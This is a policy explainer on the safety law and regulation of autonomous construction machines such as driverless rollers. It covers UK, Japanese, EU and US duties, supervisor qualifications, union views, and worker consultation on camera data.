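The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015 set additional duties for construction projects. HSE's *Managing health and safety in construction* (2015) explains what each duty holder must do, from a project's concept to its completion. The main contractor, called the principal contractor in the regulations, must plan and coordinate the work of all the firms on site. Moving a footpath across a roller's working area without telling the supervisor is a failure of coordination whether or not the roller has a driver. HSE similarly wrote in a 2024 letter that the industry knows it must plan and manage vehicle risks so that people don't come into contact with vehicles and plant.

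The regulations fit the roller less well where they refer to drivers. They define a vehicle to include any mobile work equipment, so the roller counts, but they put the duty to warn people of its movements on the driver or operator, or on someone directing them. The supervisor is the closest match, but a person watching three rollers on a tablet can't warn people near each one. The subcontractor would do better to treat the roller's alarm as the warning and make somebody responsible for testing it.

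HSE's most recent work in this area concerns smaller robots. It is drafting guidance on collaborative robots for all industries with the government's Regulatory Innovation Office, according to Construction Management's *HSE prepares guidance for using robots alongside humans*. The SafeCRobot slides suggest that guidance has been slow to appear because regulators have little data on the risks of construction robots and need their limited resources for more common dangers. Giving those dangers priority seems reasonable when falls kill so many more people, but it means that the first contractors to use driverless machines have to interpret general law for themselves.

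The British government plans to bring its 2008 machinery supply regulations into line with the EU's Machinery Regulation, which will apply in Northern Ireland from January. Because the government still accepts CE marking, a roller that meets the requirements in Northern Ireland can also be used in Great Britain.

### Japan

Japan has gone furthest in assigning duties. MLIT's safety rules start from the principle that the construction company bears primary responsibility for what happens on site, and then divide the work among four groups:

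- Makers reduce the risks and tell the others about any that remain.
- Firms that sell or rent out machines check this information and pass it on through labels and manuals.
- Contractors decide whether the machine suits the site, write a plan with 14 headings that range from zones to refuelling, and appoint the people who run it.
- Users read the information and follow it.

Neither the rental firm nor the contractor may alter the machine or its software in a way that weakens the protection the maker provided, unless the maker agrees. In the roller case, this would bar a site mechanic from raising the detector's threshold to get rid of false alarms. The contractor must also cover autonomous work in the briefing for newcomers and tell workers when the scope of that work changes. The rules carry no penalties of their own.

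The binding duties are in the Industrial Safety and Health Act, which mostly addresses employers. The labour ministry's panel says the ministry should consider other duty holders once it knows which measures it wants, and gives examples from existing law. Firms that use a machine must inspect and maintain its safety functions, firms that transfer one to a new owner must supply a machine that meets the standards, and firms that lend one must inspect and repair it. Main contractors must coordinate the different jobs and plan where the machines go. These duties cover most of the parties in the roller case, but the start-up is harder to place because it changed somebody else's machine without necessarily selling it.

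Equipment makers asked the panel for a revision of Articles 151 to 160 of the safety ordinance, which assume that a machine has a driver. Article 160, for example, requires a driver who leaves the driving position to lower the bucket to the ground and keep the machine from running away, such as by stopping the engine. An autonomous excavator digs with no one in that position. Article 158 keeps workers away from places where a moving machine could hit them unless a guide directs the machine, but a guide is little use if the machine can't follow directions.

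The panel would apply the rules for autonomous machines while a machine is in autonomous mode and the rules for remotely operated machines while it is in remote mode. This is logical, but an investigator would need a reliable record of the mode at the moment of the accident. If the supervisor had taken over two seconds before the roller reached the labourer, the rules for remotely operated machines would apply. The log therefore needs accurate times, and somebody other than the start-up should be able to read it.

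Next, each type of machine will have its own working team, which will include industry bodies and academics. The teams will report to the panel, which will deal with problems that several types of machine share. The ministry may then amend the law or issue guidelines. The panel also wants to examine certification by outside bodies. Its interim report gives no timetable.

### Does a supervisor need an operator's licence?

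The panel lists operating skill only among the measures for remote operation, which suggests that a person who just watches and stops machines may not need a driver's qualification. The Japanese industry bodies disagreed about what qualifications to require. The contractors' federation wants people with ordinary operating qualifications who also understand the whole system or work with an engineer who does. JCMA wants easier requirements for remote operation, partly because this would open the work to disabled people. The equipment makers suggest adding a short course to the existing qualification. They also asked which law should apply when someone in one country drives a machine in another.

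The EU regulation defines a supervisor only as a person responsible for supervising the machine, and sets no qualifications for the role. The United States has no national licence for roller drivers, and federal construction rules make employers responsible for using people with suitable training or experience. British law doesn't require a licence to operate most construction machines, although many sites ask for a card from an industry scheme.

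The qualifications a supervisor needs should depend on what the job allows them to do. A supervisor who can only stop a roller and call for help needs to know the site and the machine's hazards and blind spots, while one who steers it out of trouble also needs a driver's skill. A contractor that saves money by hiring supervisors without that skill must therefore keep a driver available or leave the machine where it stopped.

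The start-up in EU-OSHA's study trains operators for only two to three weeks, online or in person. The course covers working from inside the excavator and remotely, setting geofences and installing wireless stop buttons, and ends with a certificate. The start-up also gives everyone on site safety instruction. That seems reasonable for experienced operators learning a new tool, but it is very little for someone who has never driven an excavator. Laurent Hautefeuille, Bedrock's chief operating officer, says in Construction Executive's *Hands Off, Hard Hats On* (2026) that real proficiency on an excavator takes five years of trade school and nearly a decade of work.

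### What employers and unions want

Employers mostly argue for autonomy by citing a shortage of workers. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American employers' body, estimates that the industry needs about 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. John Somers of the Association of Equipment Manufacturers advises contractors who lack roller operators to consider automated rollers. The investor Ty Findley expects skilled operators to start supervising several machines at once. All three gain if autonomy spreads, though the shortage could still be real.

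The International Union of Operating Engineers (IUOE) represents machine operators in North America. Heavy Equipment Guide's *Built Robotics and the IUOE renew robotic equipment operator training partnership* reports that the union and Built Robotics will train union members as "robotic equipment operators" through 2026. The job title matters to the union because it classes supervision as work for operators. If the law let anyone supervise, a contractor could give the job to a lower-paid employee. So the union has a reason to want stricter qualification requirements than employers do. Neither side has published evidence on which supervisors prevent more injuries. A supplier could collect some by recording takeovers by former drivers and by newcomers on similar jobs.

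Both sides should worry about where future operators will come from. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that many learn on light equipment such as a trench roller, with someone experienced guiding them. Rollers are among the first machines that contractors automate. If a contractor used to start ten learners a year on rollers and now needs three people to supervise automated ones, it will eventually run short of people who can take over an excavator. Somers has a similar concern, and wants operators near retirement to pass on their knowledge as soon as possible. Contractors could set aside some rolling for trainees, but they would give up part of what automation saves them.

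### Consultation and cameras

In the EU-OSHA study, workers had no part in designing or introducing the system and became involved only at the training stage, after the contractor had bought it. European law requires employers to consult workers or their representatives on the safety consequences of new technology at the planning stage, and British law imposes similar duties. The pipe crew could have told the main contractor that people would cut across the road base, and the driver who used to run the roller would know where the ground goes soft.

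Consultation also has to cover the cameras, because a machine that detects people also records them. Three rollers with four cameras each produce 120 hours of video in a ten-hour shift, and footage that reveals a missed detection also shows who sat down for twenty minutes. The trenching system in the EU-OSHA study tracks production rates as well as pedestrians. Equipment makers told the Japanese panel that some remotely operated machines recognise the operator's face and detect when the operator looks away, to prevent mistakes. These features could stop a stranger from taking the controls, but managers could also use them to score each operator's attention every day.

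Under European and British data-protection law, an employer that collects footage of identifiable people to prevent collisions can't freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose such as timing breaks. The EU's AI Act also treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. American workers have fewer general protections, so more depends on what a union can negotiate.

Contractors also have a safety reason to limit discipline based on these logs. Suppose the log shows a labourer entering a roller's area eight times a day because the toilets are on the other side. Moving the toilets would stop the entries, but if the contractor disciplines the labourer, he may find a route that the cameras don't cover, and the log will show the same improvement. Workers will also stop reporting near misses if a report can cost them a day's pay.

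A workable agreement would let the contractor use recordings to investigate stops, near misses and injuries, and to check how often the detector misses someone. It would bar the contractor from using them to measure individual output, and set a date for deleting them. It would also let workers' representatives see the log, so that the labourers being filmed could learn how often the roller's detector had missed someone.
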